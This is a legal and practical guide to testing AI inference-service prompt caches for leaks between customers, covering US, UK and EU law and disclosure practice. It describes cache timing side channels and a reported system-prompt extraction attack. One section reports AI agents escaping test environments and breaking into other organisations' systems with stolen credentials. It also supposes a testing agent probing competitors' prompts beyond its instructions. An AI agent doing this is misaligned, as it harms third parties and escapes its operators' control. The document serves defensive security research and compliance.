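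There are also good arguments that such a test doesn't exceed authorised access. Under the statutory definition, the information must be "in the computer". The prober measures the time to first token with its own clock, and that time isn't stored on the provider's machine. The reply also doesn't contain the fact that the rival sent the template, which the prober infers from the delay and what it already knew. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court treated access as entry into a system or part of it, and courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

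Token counts are easier to classify as information because they come from the provider's computer. But the provider deliberately sends them to the customer, so it is harder to argue that the customer wasn't entitled to them.

In a case about a cache probe, a court would probably find it easier to accept that the tester had obtained information than that the tester had bypassed an access restriction. The case is therefore more likely to depend on whether the access was authorised than on the meaning of "information".

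### The Justice Department's policy on research

Since 19 May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases where the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The policy is in the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors. It defines such research in the same terms as HackerOne. The researcher must also use the results mainly to improve the security or safety of that class of service or its users.

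A self-test fits this definition well, especially if the customer reports what it finds, but a search for a rival's plans doesn't, even if it happens to reveal a flaw.

The policy also settles much of what *Van Buren* left open, but only for federal prosecutors. They may charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the person knowingly entered an area that was entirely closed to them. Breaking the terms of a web service that anyone can join isn't enough. Federal prosecutors would therefore have little basis for charging a customer that runs a self-test despite a ban in the provider's standard terms.

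The policy is less reassuring for a prober. One of its examples of a case that prosecutors may bring is a person who is authorised to use only their own account on a shared service but accesses someone else's. The example applies even if the barrier between the accounts failed, as it usually has when someone breaks in. A prober who got around a faulty separation between tenants therefore couldn't rely on the service having let the request through. The policy also treats authorisation as ended once the recipient of a clear cease-and-desist letter has received and understood it.

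The policy still appears to be in force, although the Department of Justice has archived its 2022 press release. The policy is in the Justice Manual, on a page marked as last updated in May 2022, and Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quoted that page as current on 2 October.

Even so, the policy gives defendants no rights that they can enforce in court, and the department can change it. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who apply their own states' computer-crime laws. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) writes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that California's law, for instance, is broader than the CFAA. Some state convictions for unauthorised access can also make a later federal sentence heavier, because the CFAA counts them as prior offences.

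*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten bills from seven states, including four that had become law. The bills created no offence for researchers, but they also gave good-faith research no safe harbour.

The policy has no effect on civil claims, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out. Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue within two years, though most claimants would have to show losses of at least $5,000 within one year. Losses include the reasonable cost of investigating and repairing the problem. If a provider's engineers spent 60 hours investigating a probe at $100 an hour, the $6,000 cost would pass the threshold. (These figures are invented.)

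The rival may find it harder to sue than the provider would. *Van Buren* describes damage and loss as technological harms, such as corrupted files. If news of a merger leaked and the deal collapsed, the lost profit probably wouldn't count, although the cost of tracing the leak might.

### Contract and communications law

A breach-of-contract claim is simpler because the provider doesn't need to show that the customer entered a part of the system that was closed to them. It has to prove that the customer broke a valid term, and a ban on testing the cache could be such a term. Damages for a self-test would usually be small, since the customer paid for its requests and exposed nobody's data. The provider is more likely to close the account than to sue. A rival normally has no contract with the tester, so it would have to sue on other grounds.

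The Stored Communications Act is one of two federal laws that protect communications directly. The act makes it an offence to obtain a communication in "electronic storage" by accessing, without authorisation, a facility that provides an electronic communication service. In a self-test, the tester looks for its own communications, and the act has an exception for access that a user authorises to communications of, or intended for, that user.

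The Stored Communications Act does not clearly cover a probe of a prompt cache. An inference service may not count as a communication service. The act defines "electronic storage" as temporary storage incidental to sending a message, or storage for backup, whereas a prompt cache exists to save computation. The cache also holds the model's intermediate numbers instead of the prompt, and the prober receives neither. A semantic cache that returned another customer's stored answer would be much closer to what the act covers, because the prober would then have the text of somebody else's communication. The act also exempts conduct that the service provider authorises, so here, unusually, the provider's permission could defeat another customer's claim.

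The Wiretap Act covers intercepting a communication's contents, which it defines to include any information about the communication's "substance, purport, or meaning". That definition might cover a confirmed guess about a rival's prompt. But courts have generally required the interception to happen while the message is in transit, and a cache probe happens after the prompt has arrived.

The act is more relevant to the network side channel, where an eavesdropper studies encrypted packets. A customer that records its own connection is a party to the communication, and federal law generally allows a party to record it. That exception wouldn't cover someone who recorded a stranger's connection. They could argue that packet sizes aren't contents of the communication, but this would look weaker if they used the sizes to work out what the stranger had asked.

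### Trade secrets and OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

Trade-secret law gives the rival a claim that doesn't depend on access to a computer. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. A competitor may not acquire it by "improper means", which include theft, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy, and espionage by electronic or other means. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful.

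This difference favours self-tests. A customer that uses its own random strings to work out a cache's scope is examining a service it bought, which looks like reverse engineering. If the contract bans reverse engineering, the customer might still be liable for breach of contract, but not for taking a trade secret.

A probe looks more like espionage, even if the prober breaks no other law. In *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), two photographers took pictures of a half-built chemical plant from an aeroplane for an unnamed client. They hadn't trespassed, but a federal appeals court held under Texas law that photographing the plant from the air was an improper way to discover its secret process. Timing a shared cache to discover a competitor's plans is similar, because the prober uses an unusual vantage point to learn what the competitor had taken reasonable steps to hide. The competitor would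 still have to show that the fact revealed was a trade secret. Not all confidential information qualifies, and in *Durenleau* the court held that the employer's passwords were not trade secrets.

If the prober knew that a former employee had taken the template in breach of a duty of secrecy, using it could be unlawful whether or not the cache test produced a hit.

No court has yet settled how these rules apply to prompts, and the case that seemed likely to do so ended without a ruling. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system for medical professionals, sued its competitor Pathway Medical and its co-founder Louis Mullie in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that they had tricked its model into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each user's question. One alleged input combined a question about an antibiotic with a request for the prompt,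 and the request had a zero in place of the letter "o".

According to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of stealing medical credentials to get in. OpenEvidence's claims included computer fraud, breach of contract, hacking to reach copyrighted material, and theft of trade secrets.

On 16 June, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway argued that OpenEvidence hadn't alleged access to any nonpublic information, and that questioning a model through a public interface was lawful reverse engineering. OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint on 21 August. In October it dropped the case without prejudice, so it could bring the claims again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that Doximity,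 which OpenEvidence was already suing, had bought Pathway, and that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the claims in the Doximity case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence settled a similar case against Veracity Health.

The Pathway dispute therefore doesn't establish whether extracting a prompt is lawful. Pathway allegedly obtained the prompt's text from the company that wrote it, through a system designed to answer questions. A cache prober gets much less text, which could help its defence, but it learns about a third party that never offered to answer the prober's questions, which could help the other side. Reverse engineering is a weaker defence for the prober, because it is examining another customer's activity rather than the product it bought.

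Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) also asks whether details that a model freely gives out can still be a trade secret. By the same reasoning, a prober might argue that a company hasn't taken reasonable measures to protect its template if it sends it through a gateway known to share caches. A confidentiality clause and a record of testing would help the company answer that argument. The alleged use of stolen credentials also suggests that a company opening a second account to test for leaks should give its real name, since it gains nothing from a false one and might later have to explain it.

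### When an AI agent goes beyond the test

A company might ask an AI agent, a program that uses a model to plan and carry out a task with little supervision, to find out whether prompts leak between customers. If random strings reveal nothing, the agent might try templates belonging to the company's competitors because they seem more likely to produce a hit, even though no employee chose to probe anyone.

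This failure is plausible given what happened at AI companies in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get information they needed for a task (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests, and *Media Monitor* (2026) later put the number of incidents at four. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), prompts in some of the Anthropic tests told the models that everything around them was simulated, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet.

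The Anthropic incidents are especially relevant to cache tests because a company can own every account in the test while sharing the cache with other customers. The company might tell its agent that all the accounts belong to it, and the agent could then treat a hit on a stranger's prompt as part of the exercise.

Criminal liability is doubtful because the CFAA requires intentional access. In Johnson's article, Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit who helped to develop the good-faith research policy, says he wouldn't use the current CFAA to bring a charge over these incidents. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if the reports had said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", they would read like a criminal indictment. The two views are compatible, because Ohm's comparison shows how serious the conduct was, while Bailey's doubt is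 about whether any person had the required intent. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Just Security), Sokhansanj (2026) also identifies the assumption that a human intended the break-in as the weak point of hacking law, and suggests that Congress may need to act.

The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that ignorance becomes a weaker excuse with each incident, because companies now know what their agents can do. That argument is more persuasive for negligence than for crime. A company that knows its agent might exceed its instructions doesn't necessarily intend it to, but can reasonably be expected to take precautions. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that civil suits would most likely rest on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.

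A recent case also concerns who counts as the person using the computer. Perplexity's browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for its users, and Amazon sued after Perplexity kept letting the assistant onto Amazon's site against Amazon's wishes. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity, finding that Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim. McCarthy explains that the judges regarded the assistant as "a tool, not a person" and held that the users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers.

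If other courts follow that reasoning, the company that runs a cache-testing agent is more likely than the agent's developer to count as the one accessing the service. But the law firm ZwillGen notes that the court didn't decide whether a developer could control an agent closely enough to be responsible for its access, or whether a developer could be liable under other laws. FindLaw reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case.

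Responsibility would therefore depend largely on what the company told the agent to do and how the company acted afterwards. If it told the agent to find out what competitors were sending, it intended the probe, and using an agent would excuse it no more than using a script. If it restricted the agent to random strings and the agent disobeyed, a criminal case would be weak. The company could still be in breach of its contract with the provider, since breach usually doesn't require intent, and a competitor could claim negligence if the probe caused it a loss. If employees saw the guesses in the agent's records and let the agent continue, they would find it much harder to deny intent.

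A consultant who runs the agent for a customer may also be liable. The contract between them can decide who pays for a mistake, but another tenant whose prompts the agent looked for could still sue either one. Neither is likely to escape liability by blaming the software. Baker McKenzie's *United States* (2026) argues that companies and their people are generally accountable for what agents do, and cites a California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm by itself.

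Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators", according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Depending on the final definition, the term could cover a company that runs an agent for a cache test.

Technical limits on an agent are more reliable than instructions. In *New legal questions agentic pen testing*, the barrister Richard Hanstock observes that a human tester knows when to stop, whereas an agent needs a coded rule, rate limits and automatic stop conditions. A cache test is safest when an ordinary program generates the random strings and sends them from the two test accounts, while the agent only analyses the results. This prevents the agent from writing prompts that guess at a competitor's. The program should also keep a copy of every request, because the company may need to prove that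 it never searched for anyone else's text.

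## How do the United Kingdom and European countries treat such a test?

A company in London or Lisbon that tests an American inference service must obey both the law where it works and the law where the service runs. In the United Kingdom, section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes unauthorised access to computer material a crime. The Act covers anyone who acts from within the country, even if the server is abroad. A prosecutor doesn't have to show damage or loss, and a conviction can bring up to two years in prison.

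### Section 1, element by element

The offence has four elements, and a prosecutor must prove them all.

| Element | Self-test with random strings | Probe with a rival's template |
|---|---|---|
| The person causes a computer to perform a function | Yes, with every request | Yes, with every request |
| They intend to secure access to a program or data | Yes, to the model and their own stored prompt | Arguably also to the rival's stored prompt |
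| That access is unauthorised | No, unless the provider has withheld consent | Probably, unless the provider allows such searches |
| They know it is unauthorised | No, if they honestly believe the provider allows it | Usually, if they know the prompts are meant to be separate |

The second element is the most uncertain for a prober. Under section 17, a person secures access to data by altering it, copying or moving it, using it, or having the computer output it. A prober receives none of the rival's text, but a cache hit makes the service reuse the numbers it computed from that text. A prosecutor could argue that this counts as using the data. The prober could reply that the provider designed the service to reuse those numbers, and that the probe revealed only a delay or a token count. No British court appears to have decided the point.

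If a hit counts as access, a prober could commit the offence even without getting a hit. Section 1 covers attempts to gain access, so sending a request with the necessary intent and knowledge is enough.

British law may be stricter than American law on the third element. In a 1999 extradition case, *ex parte Allison*, an American Express employee was allowed to open the customer accounts assigned to her, but she opened others and passed on details for use in card fraud. The House of Lords held that permission to see some data doesn't extend to other data of the same kind. By that reasoning, a customer's right to use its own stored prompts doesn't give it a right to use a rival's, even if the service doesn't block access to them.

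Consent can also depend on a message's purpose. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server consents to ordinary emails, but not to emails sent to disrupt the system. The case concerned a different offence in the Act, and a paced self-test does not disrupt the system. But a provider whose terms expressly ban cache tests could use the same reasoning to argue that it never consented to one. A tester who had read the ban would then find it hard to deny knowing that the provider had not consented. Written permission from the provider removes both problems.

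The provider's permission might protect a prober. Access is authorised if anyone entitled to control it consents, and the provider controls access to its own cache. The rival might then have no remedy under the Act, although it never agreed to the search.

### Good motives are no defence

Section 1 contains no exception for research or for acts in the public interest. On 31 December 2004, the security consultant Daniel Cuthbert donated through a charity's tsunami appeal website, came to suspect it was fake, and sent it a request designed to reach files outside the public area. He took nothing and did no damage. In October 2005, a London magistrates' court convicted him under section 1, fined him £400 and ordered him to pay £600 in costs.

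Prosecutors can decide that a case isn't in the public interest. A researcher who had entered a criminal's network told The Record that a senior police officer had given this reassurance (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). Researchers and industry groups reply that nobody can run a business or buy professional insurance on that basis. Suspicion alone can also harm researchers. The consultant Simon Whittaker told Computer Weekly that he narrowly avoided arrest after police mistakenly linked his work to the 2017 WannaCry attack (*UK government pledges to rewrite Computer Misuse Act*, 2025).

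### The promised defence

The government rejected a research defence in January 2025, when the science minister, Patrick Vallance, argued that it could create a loophole for criminals. But on 3 December that year, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities", provided they "meet certain safeguards".

In February 2026, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told a committee of MPs that the question was now how to reform the Act, not whether to. According to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), the opposition had proposed a review of a defence for "ethical vulnerability research". The proposed definition of such research would have covered unauthorised access, but only if the researchers shared their findings solely with those responsible for the system's security. The defence would therefore have excluded published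 audits like those of Gu and colleagues or Fahey, and a company would have lost its protection if it warned a gateway's other customers that their prompts were exposed. Narayan objected that the proposal covered only essential services and their suppliers, and said a workable defence would have to apply across the economy.

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, placed the reform in a National Security Bill. Eight days later, The Record reported, citing people briefed on the proposals, that the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to be British nationals with an accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which only about 300 people hold, or 0.4% of the sector's workforce. They would also have to carry out tests in person and stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability.

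### What those terms would mean for an audit

A cache audit may not count as scanning, which usually means sending automated requests to many machines to see which services are reachable and which have known flaws. In an audit, the tester sends prompts from a paid account to study a cache behind the public interface.

Even if it did count, the duty to stop would affect the two kinds of audit differently. In a timing audit, no single reply identifies a leak, so the tester could argue that identification comes only when the planned 250 pairs are complete. But if the tester calculated the result after every pair, and the leak were as clear as the one Fahey found at Fireworks, the result would pass the threshold of 10⁻⁸ after about 140 pairs, by the approximation used earlier. The tester would then have to stop with 110 pairs unsent. A tester who waited until the end to calculate the result,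 which is better statistical practice, could send all 250.

If the test uses token counts, the flaw could appear at the second of the four requests, when account B gets a hit on account A's string. The tester would then have to stop before sending the unrelated string, which checks whether the service reports cached tokens for everything. Sending that string first would solve this problem, but the tester still couldn't repeat the test to confirm the hit. Critics told The Record that system owners routinely want proof before they act on a report.

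The rule about testing in person also creates a difficulty because the audit has to run as a script to measure a gap of 40 milliseconds. The Record reports that the proposals would bar accredited researchers from directing others to act for them, which would disrupt the usual practice of senior staff overseeing juniors or automated tools. The proposals didn't address AI agents.

These terms are also poorly suited to stopping probes. The first hit in a self-test is only the start of the evidence, but someone who wants to know whether a rival is preparing a merger learns the secret from that hit, so a rule that makes them stop there comes too late. Accreditation shows that someone is competent, but it doesn't show whose prompts they are looking for.

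Most self-tests wouldn't need the defence, because the provider's consent makes the access lawful. The defence would matter mainly to a tester whose provider forbids cache tests.

### The government's reasons and the critics' replies

Ministers worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Jarvis said in a written answer that reform must not undermine law enforcement's ability to act against cyber criminals (Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026)). In the Lords debate of 4 March 2026, Lord Fuller objected that even a limited defence risked creating a hacker's charter. Lord Katz replied for the government that officials were working with system owners as well as security firms, and had briefed more than 100 industry and expert stakeholders (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)).

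Critics answer that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules and haven't reported difficulty prosecuting criminals. This is some evidence against the loophole argument, but it comes from an industry that wants the change, and problems may have gone unreported. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, objects that tying protection to professional roles or certifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

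Supporters of reform also cite the cost of cyber attacks, which Holmes, in *Amendment 360*, puts at £27 billion a year. That figure covers all attacks, so it doesn't show how much a legal defence would save.

British law already has a defence that depends on what the researcher did and requires no accreditation. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to re-identify people in anonymised data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. Researchers have a defence if they were testing how well the anonymisation worked, meant no harm, reasonably believed that the test was in the public interest, and notified that organisation or the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible. A similar defence for cache tests could require testers to use only their own text. This condition would be easy to check from the records, and someone probing for other customers' text could not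 meet it.

### Where the bill stands

The defence is not yet law. On 3 December 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) still described the National Security Bill as forthcoming. On 9 December, the government launched a National Cyber Action Plan and again promised a defence, this time so "cyber security companies can test organisations' defences". Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* reports that the plan doesn't specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply. The terms reported in May may therefore have changed. A law firm that tests its own AI supplier isn't a cyber security company, so it can't assume that the defence will cover it.

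Two measures with similar names don't contain the defence. The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 is a separate law about hostile foreign states. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers the duties of essential services and their suppliers. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* confirms that the government expects to use the National Security Bill for the defence instead.

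### The European Union's minimum rules

EU countries write their own criminal laws, but a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems sets a minimum that binds all of them except Denmark. They must punish anyone who intentionally accesses all or part of a system "without right" by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. Access is without right if neither the owner nor anyone else with rights over the system permits it, and national law doesn't permit it either.

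A self-test from paid accounts doesn't infringe any security measure. The directive's preamble also says that breaking a service's terms of use shouldn't lead to criminal liability when it is the only reason for calling the access unauthorised. This is more reassuring than British law for a tester whose contract bans cache tests. But national laws can be stricter than the directive, so the tester still needs to check local law.

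As in the United States, whether a probe infringes a security measure probably depends on whether the provider tries to keep its customers' caches separate.

Another EU directive, NIS2 of 2022, encourages member states to protect security researchers from prosecution and civil liability, but leaves the method to them.

### Portugal's Article 8-A

Portugal added one of Europe's most detailed protections for researchers when it adopted NIS2. Decree-Law 125/2025 of 4 December 2025, in force since April 2026, inserted Article 8-A into the country's cybercrime law. The article exempts researchers from punishment for illegal access and illegal interception if they meet all its conditions.

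| Condition | Self-test with random strings | Guess at a named rival's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The sole intention is to find vulnerabilities that the researcher didn't create, and to improve security by disclosing them | Met if the tester plans to report what it finds | Not met if the tester also wants to know the rival's plans |
| The researcher seeks no economic advantage beyond normal professional pay | Met by salaried staff | Not met if the company hopes to gain commercially |
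| The researcher immediately reports any vulnerability to the system's owner, the national cybersecurity authority and whoever is responsible for any protected personal data obtained | Straightforward, because the tester wrote all the text | Difficult, because a hit doesn't show who sent the text |
| The researcher does only what is necessary to find the vulnerability, without disrupting the service, damaging data or causing other harm | Met if the number of requests is justified and the pace is moderate | Not met, because random strings would reveal the same flaw |
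| The research doesn't violate data-protection law | Met, because random letters describe nobody | Probably not met if the prompt names people |

The article also bans certain techniques outright, including denial-of-service attacks, phishing, password theft and malicious software. A self-test uses none of these.

Article 8-A sets no maximum number of requests and doesn't require researchers to stop at the first sign of a flaw. It limits them to what is necessary, which suits an audit much better than the British proposal does. A tester can justify a few hundred pairs for a timing test, but would have to explain sending thousands of requests to a service that reports token counts. A short written plan with the statistical reasoning would help show that every request was needed.

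The first two conditions are harder for an ordinary business to meet than for a researcher. A company that tests only to decide whether to renew a contract isn't acting solely to improve security through disclosure, and a company that uses the result to negotiate a discount is seeking an economic advantage. A bug bounty is also doubtful, because it rewards the finding and may not count as normal pay.

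Researchers must also keep the data they obtain confidential and delete it within ten days after the owner fixes the flaw. This could conflict with the tester's need to keep records proving that it never searched for anyone else's text. The tester can argue that its own random strings and clock readings aren't data obtained from the system, but it would be wise to agree with the provider on what to keep.

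The researcher isn't punishable either if the system's owner consents, but must still report any vulnerability to the national authority. For a test through a gateway, that again means consent from both the gateway's operator and the provider.

Article 8-A protects only against punishment for those two offences under Portuguese law. A provider can still close the account or sue for breach of contract, and the article does not protect a company in Lisbon that tests a server in Virginia from prosecution in the United States.

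### Belgium and Germany

Belgium has protected researchers since February 2023 and now does so through its NIS2 law of April 2024. The protection is open to anyone, regardless of accreditation or nationality. Researchers must act without intent to defraud or harm, and do no more than is necessary and proportionate to verify that a vulnerability exists. They must send a brief notice to the system's operator and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium within 24 hours of discovering a potential vulnerability, and a full report within 72 hours. They can't publish anything without the Centre's agreement.

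The word "verify" matters in practice because it lets a Belgian tester who sees one hit in the token counts repeat the test a few times to rule out a faulty reading. The reported British terms would end the test at the first hit. But the Belgian deadlines are short, and a tester who spreads 250 pairs over several days and sees a strong early result may already have discovered a *potential* vulnerability. It would be safer to send the brief notice then and finish the planned run before the full report is due.

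The main drawback of the Belgian protection is that a researcher who relied on it would need the Centre's agreement to publish. Gu and colleagues released their findings after a fixed period, and a researcher could do the same under the Belgian rules only with that agreement.

German law is less settled. Section 202a of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who, without authorisation, gains access to specially protected data that isn't meant for them by overcoming the protection. A self-test falls outside this, since the tester's stored strings are its own. A probe of a cache that all customers share might also fall outside it, because there is no protection to overcome. A probe that gets through a faulty separation between customers is a harder case, and the prober's best argument is that getting a yes-or-no answer isn't access to the data.

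But German courts don't require the protection to be strong. In January 2024, a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 under section 202a. While investigating a fault for a client, he had found a database password in plain text in a company's software. He used it to look inside the database, discovered that the company's customers' data was exposed, and reported the problem.

In November 2024, the German justice ministry proposed that access shouldn't count as unauthorised if it was necessary to find a security flaw and the researcher intended to report the flaw to someone who could fix it. The governing coalition collapsed that month, and the draft lapsed when the parliament's term ended. In 2025, the next coalition promised to give security research legal certainty while preventing abuse. A tester in Germany should check whether parliament has passed such a rule before relying on it.

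The 2024 draft would have suited an audit well, because it required no accreditation, set no deadline, and included a necessity test that would have allowed hundreds of timed requests. It would have excluded most probes, since a prober who wants a rival's secret usually doesn't intend to report the leak.

### When someone else's prompt is personal data

A probe can break EU law even if it isn't hacking. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It doesn't protect companies as such, so a hit on a games studio's standing instructions normally reveals no personal data. But a hit on a clinic's referral letter that includes a patient's name and diagnosis does reveal personal data, because it suggests that somebody has recently written about that patient's illness.

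The GDPR still applies if the prober only inferred the fact. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online. A spouse's name in a declaration could reveal an official's sexual orientation, and the court held that information which reveals a sensitive fact indirectly gets the same strict protection as a direct statement of it. A confirmed diagnosis would therefore count as health data. A false hit would too, since inaccurate information about a person is still personal data, which is why the GDPR gives people the right to correct it.

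Whether a prompt without a name is personal data depends on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that data with the names replaced by codes can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people and not for one that can't. A description of an unnamed employee's dismissal might identify the employee to a former colleague but not to a stranger.

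A company that guesses at such a prompt decides why and how to use the data, which makes it a controller, the GDPR's term for the organisation responsible. It needs a lawful basis, most likely legitimate interests, which requires the processing to be necessary for a real purpose that the person's interests don't outweigh. Checking a supplier's security is a real purpose, but the search isn't necessary if random letters would reveal the same leak. For health data, the company also needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent, and none obviously fits.

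A probe that finds no leak still involves processing personal data, because the prober has typed the patient's name and supposed diagnosis into a prompt and sent them to an inference service. In the most serious cases, fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under EU data protection law, a clinic that uses an inference service is usually the controller, and the provider handles the data on its instructions, so the provider can't allow another customer to look for that data. The United Kingdom kept similar rules after leaving the EU. It also has a separate offence of knowingly or recklessly obtaining personal data without the controller's consent, punishable by a fine. This offence may cover a tester who has only the provider's consent, which might be enough to avoid liability under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act. Unlike section 1, the data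 offence has a public-interest defence, but it would be hard to justify searching for other customers' data under it if the tester could have used random strings instead.

A self-test with random strings avoids all these duties. A tester that wants realistic prompts should invent the people in them, because its customers' details are personal data even when it holds them lawfully. If a semantic cache returns another customer's answer by accident, the GDPR is a further reason to delete the text as soon as the investigation allows.

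### When it is a protected communication

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of messages on public networks, whether or not they contain personal data. Member states must prohibit anyone but the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting these messages without consent.

The directive probably doesn't cover a prompt that is already in a provider's cache. It applies to communications services, and the EU's telecoms code defines the relevant kind as one that lets people exchange information with each other. A customer who prompts a model exchanges information with a machine. But the directive does protect the prompt while it travels to the provider over a public network.

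The directive protects "related traffic data" as well as the message. This matters for the network side channel, in which an observer studies the size and timing of encrypted packets. Someone who records a stranger's connection can't rely on the argument, available in the United States, that packet sizes aren't part of a message's contents. The 2013 directive on attacks against information systems also makes it a crime to intercept private transmissions intentionally and without right.

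A company may record its own connection while it sends its own prompts, but it should record nothing else. On an office network, a careless capture can include colleagues' and visitors' traffic. The company can keep that traffic out by running the test on a separate machine and saving only the packets between that machine and the inference service.

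## What should a tester do after finding a leak?

Suppose a law firm opens two accounts at a gateway, and one account gets a cache hit on the other's random string in all five planned trials. If every control also worked, the firm has shown that separate customers share a cache and should stop testing. It can move its confidential work to a route that passed the same test without waiting for a reply. Getting the leak fixed takes longer and normally means coordinated disclosure: a private report, an agreed date, a retest and then publication.

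### Reporting privately

The firm should keep little more than what another engineer would need to repeat the result: the random strings, the time and identifier of each request, the model and route, the token counts or response times, and all the controls and failed trials. Anthropic's disclosure policy of February 2025 probably permits these records, because Anthropic asks in it for logs and proof-of-concept scripts. Read literally, the policy's rule that researchers may not "retain any data that you collect" would forbid even these records, but it presumably covers data from Anthropic's systems, not the researcher's own measurements.

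Someone who didn't run the test should check the report before the tester sends it. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer who finds a flaw in another company's software has a second engineer review the report. For a cache test, the reviewer might notice that the unrelated control string also produced hits.

A tester who finds a leak through a gateway should report it to both the gateway and the provider. Anthropic appears to allow this. It tells researchers not to reveal a flaw to third parties until it gives written notice, but it also asks them to report a flaw affecting several AI services to each company separately, and promises never to restrict reports about similar flaws elsewhere.

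The firm should propose a publication date in its first message, and Anthropic asks researchers to include any plans to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both insist that reports be unconditional, so a tester can't withhold details until the company pays or promises something. It can still propose a date if the report already contains everything the company needs to fix the leak. A customer renegotiating its contract should keep the leak out of those talks. A message that describes the leak and asks for a discount would look like extortion, whatever the customer intended.

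Both companies aim to acknowledge reports within three business days. A tester who has heard nothing after a week should try another address before assuming the company isn't interested.

### If another organisation's data appears

If a semantic cache returns text written for somebody else, the tester should stop, tell the provider or gateway at once, and then delete every copy of the text. The test program may have logged the reply, and a nightly backup may have copied the log. An engineer may have pasted the text into a chat with a colleague, or into another AI service to ask what it was, which would disclose it to one more company. A test program avoids most of these copies if it saves its own requests in full but only the timings and token counts of the replies.

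If somebody has threatened to sue or the police are involved, the tester should take legal advice before deleting anything. In the United States, a court can penalise a party for destroying evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. A lawyer may be able to agree with the provider on what to delete, or hold a sealed copy until the dispute ends. In either case, the tester should keep a note of when the text appeared, who saw it and when it was deleted. The note shouldn't repeat any of the text.

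Directly warning an organisation that the text seems to identify could reach the wrong party and spread the secret further, because a name in a legal draft may belong to the sender's client or opponent. The provider or gateway is better placed to warn the right customer, since it knows which account sent the request. If neither responds, a lawyer can advise on whether to approach a regulator. A law firm that recognises the other side in one of its own cases needs advice immediately, and whoever saw the text should stay off that case in the meantime.

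### Two disclosure histories

Gu and colleagues reported their results in October 2024 to all eight providers where they had detected caching. These included Anthropic, whose cache sharing within an organisation matched its documentation and therefore wasn't a vulnerability. The researchers gave providers 60 days before publishing but waited longer, and at least five providers made changes.

The figure of five includes documentation updates as well as technical fixes, and counts only changes the researchers knew about. Some of the five may have only documented their sharing, and other providers may have fixed theirs without the researchers knowing. Every provider had a deadline, so there is no comparison to show whether it caused the changes. Still, several companies were able to act in roughly that time, and researchers who set a deadline can still extend it.

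Independent testing also suggests that one provider fixed its leak. Fireworks was one of the seven providers that shared caches globally in 2024. When Fahey tested it directly a year later, separate accounts no longer showed any sharing.

Percy Liang, one of the researchers behind the 2024 tests, had co-founded Together AI, one of the 17 companies tested. Gu and colleagues disclosed this and stated that Together hadn't seen the results before publication. A customer with a stake in a competitor of its supplier should also disclose it, or the supplier may suspect that the report is a commercial attack.

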